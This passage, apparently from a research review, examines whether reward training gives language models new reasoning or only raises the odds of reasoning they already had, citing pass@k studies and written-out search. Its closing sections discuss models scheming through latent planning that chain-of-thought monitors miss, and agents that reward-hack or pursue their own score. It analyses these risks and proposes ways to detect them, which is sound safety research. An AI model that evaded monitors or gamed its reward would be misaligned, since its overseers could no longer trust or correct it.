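| Cards as pictures, problems solved | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets as text, correct steps | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Streets as pictures, correct steps | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The copies given further supervised training had apparently come to rely on the old rules. The copies trained with reward improved, but only by a few points on the card task. Reward training also depended on the initial supervised training. Without it, every reward run on the text version of the card task failed because the model rambled and the program could not score its answers.

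Later work attributes much of the gap to the supervised data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes it to using the same instructions in every training example. Supervised models adapted to new rules when the instructions varied, and they did better on harder problems, including larger Sokoban levels with more boxes, when the solutions included written reasoning. Models trained with both changes matched or beat those trained with reward. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

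Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how the amount of training data affects generalization in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Supervised training generalized much better when it had as many correct solutions as reward training had used. It did equally well when they matched the total number of attempts, and better still when they also mixed data from different sources.

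So a language model can learn a general method without reward training. Reward training as normally used may still have an advantage, because the model produces its own large and varied set of solutions. These comparisons don't test whether the general method involves search, since a model can follow a new card rule without search by reading the rule and substituting 13 for 10 in a familiar calculation.

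### New ability or better odds

Reward training might create a search process that the model lacked, or it might only make existing ways of reasoning more frequent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

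Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Its average pass@1 over the two problems is 16 per cent. In 256 attempts it is almost certain to solve A, and its chance of solving B is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent. If reward training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on A and lowers it to zero on B, average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

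Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

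Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved, and found that the starting model had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of the 25. The starting model also assigned high probability to the reward-trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Unlike training with reward, training on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k at every value of k.

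*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small mathematics model. After reward training, the model solved 29 problems that it had previously failed when always choosing its most likely token. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

Other experiments have found gains that repeated attempts cannot match, at least in the numbers tried:

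- In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads pictures solved no mazes with at least five steps or two turns, even in 512 attempts. After reward training, it solved about 10 per cent of the mazes with two turns and some longer than any in training.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that a model never solved in 128 attempts. After reward training in stages, it solved all of them.
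- The search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16, a much smaller number than Yue and colleagues allowed.

The number of early successes may explain why the results differ. GRPO, a common method, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If a new strategy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about eight in every 1,000 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If it succeeds once in a million, only about eight in every million groups will. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found in an artificial environment that the expected number of groups with a success largely determined whether a model learned a new action, although luck decided the outcome when that number was near the threshold for learning.

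This is a version of the 2019 paper's concern about reachability. Reward can strengthen a search procedure that occasionally works, and training in stages can lead to one, but reward cannot reinforce a search that never succeeds.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as outside a model's ability only if the model would never solve it, even with unlimited attempts. By this definition, almost no problem is outside a model's ability, because most language models give every possible text some tiny probability. Raising the chance of success from one in a billion to one in two would then only shift probability, although for practical purposes it is a new ability.

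### Search written out in words

A language model can also search in the text it writes. For example, a model asked to make 24 from the cards 2, 3, 4 and 10 might write that 10 × 2 + 3 + 4 is 27, which is too high, and then that 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 is 24, which works. This text contains a goal, two candidates and a comparison of each candidate with the goal.

The written attempts serve as memory, and the network runs again for each new token. A 40-layer model writing 100 tokens can run up to 4,000 layers of computation in sequence, as long as the text records the intermediate results. A search too long for one pass can therefore fit into a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

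Chu and colleagues tested how much further attempts helped on the card task. A program checked each equation the model proposed and returned the result, and the model then tried again with all its earlier attempts in view. With one round, reward training improved success under the new rule by 0.48 percentage points. With three, five and ten rounds, the gains were 2.15, 2.99 and 5.99 points for the same total computation. The checking program did part of the scoring, so the model and the program carried out the search together.

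In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a similar game and drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Reward-trained models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and with new tree shapes, so they were reusing parts of earlier solutions. They remained weak on trees that branch mainly to the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)), possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to *a* before working out the rest, which requires planning within a forward pass.

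Training with reward can encourage a language model to write out a search more than training on text prediction does. People usually publish the solution and leave out the failed attempts, so text prediction does less to encourage writing them. A reward for the final answer encourages failed attempts that lead to the right one, unless the reward also penalizes length. But some failed attempts do appear in ordinary text, and Yue and colleagues found that a model with no reward training already wrote some long solutions in which it checked its own work. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which reward training mainly affected a few tokens where the model was uncertain how to continue. Substituting the reward-trained model's choices at those tokens into the original model's output recovered most of the reward-trained model's accuracy. This would fit a model that had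 already learned the steps of a search and became better at deciding when to use them.

When a language model searches by writing out its reasoning, whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as the system. A single forward pass may produce the next word without any search. The model and its text together can meet all three conditions, because the text contains a goal and the system compares candidates and keeps the one that scores best. It seems reasonable to call this system a mesa-optimizer while it is searching, if the text determines the answer. However, its objective usually comes from the prompt and lasts only as long as the task.

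Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that text. If they change "27, too high" to "24, correct" and the model stops there, it was using the written verdict. If it still gives the right equation, it either checked the sum again or had already found the answer without the text. Search inside a single forward pass, like the latent planning of rhymes and articles, is harder to detect. Hanna and Ameisen warn that such planning could let models scheme without alerting monitors that read their reasoning.

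### Agents that go after their own score

Reward hacking happens when the reward is flawed, so an agent can score well by doing something its designers did not want. A misgeneralizing agent received correct rewards, but they were consistent with more than one goal.

At least three mechanisms could make an agent seek a high score. Training may have reinforced particular tricks, which the agent repeats in similar situations. The agent may represent a high score as a goal and use learned rules to pursue it. Or it may compare several plans by the score it expects from each, which would make it a mesa-optimizer.

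Behavioural tests can help separate the first mechanism from the other two. For example, researchers could give an agent a scorer with a kind of flaw that never occurred in training and mention the flaw only in the documentation. An agent that exploited it would be doing more than repeating an exploit learned in training. To distinguish the second mechanism from the third, researchers would need to find the internal signals for different plans, lower the score of the preferred plan and check whether the agent switched to another. To show that the objective lasts, they would have to find the same signals steering the agent across unrelated tasks.

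The distinction affects how developers should respond. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a biased internal estimate of reward. Giving such an agent a better model of its environment could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.
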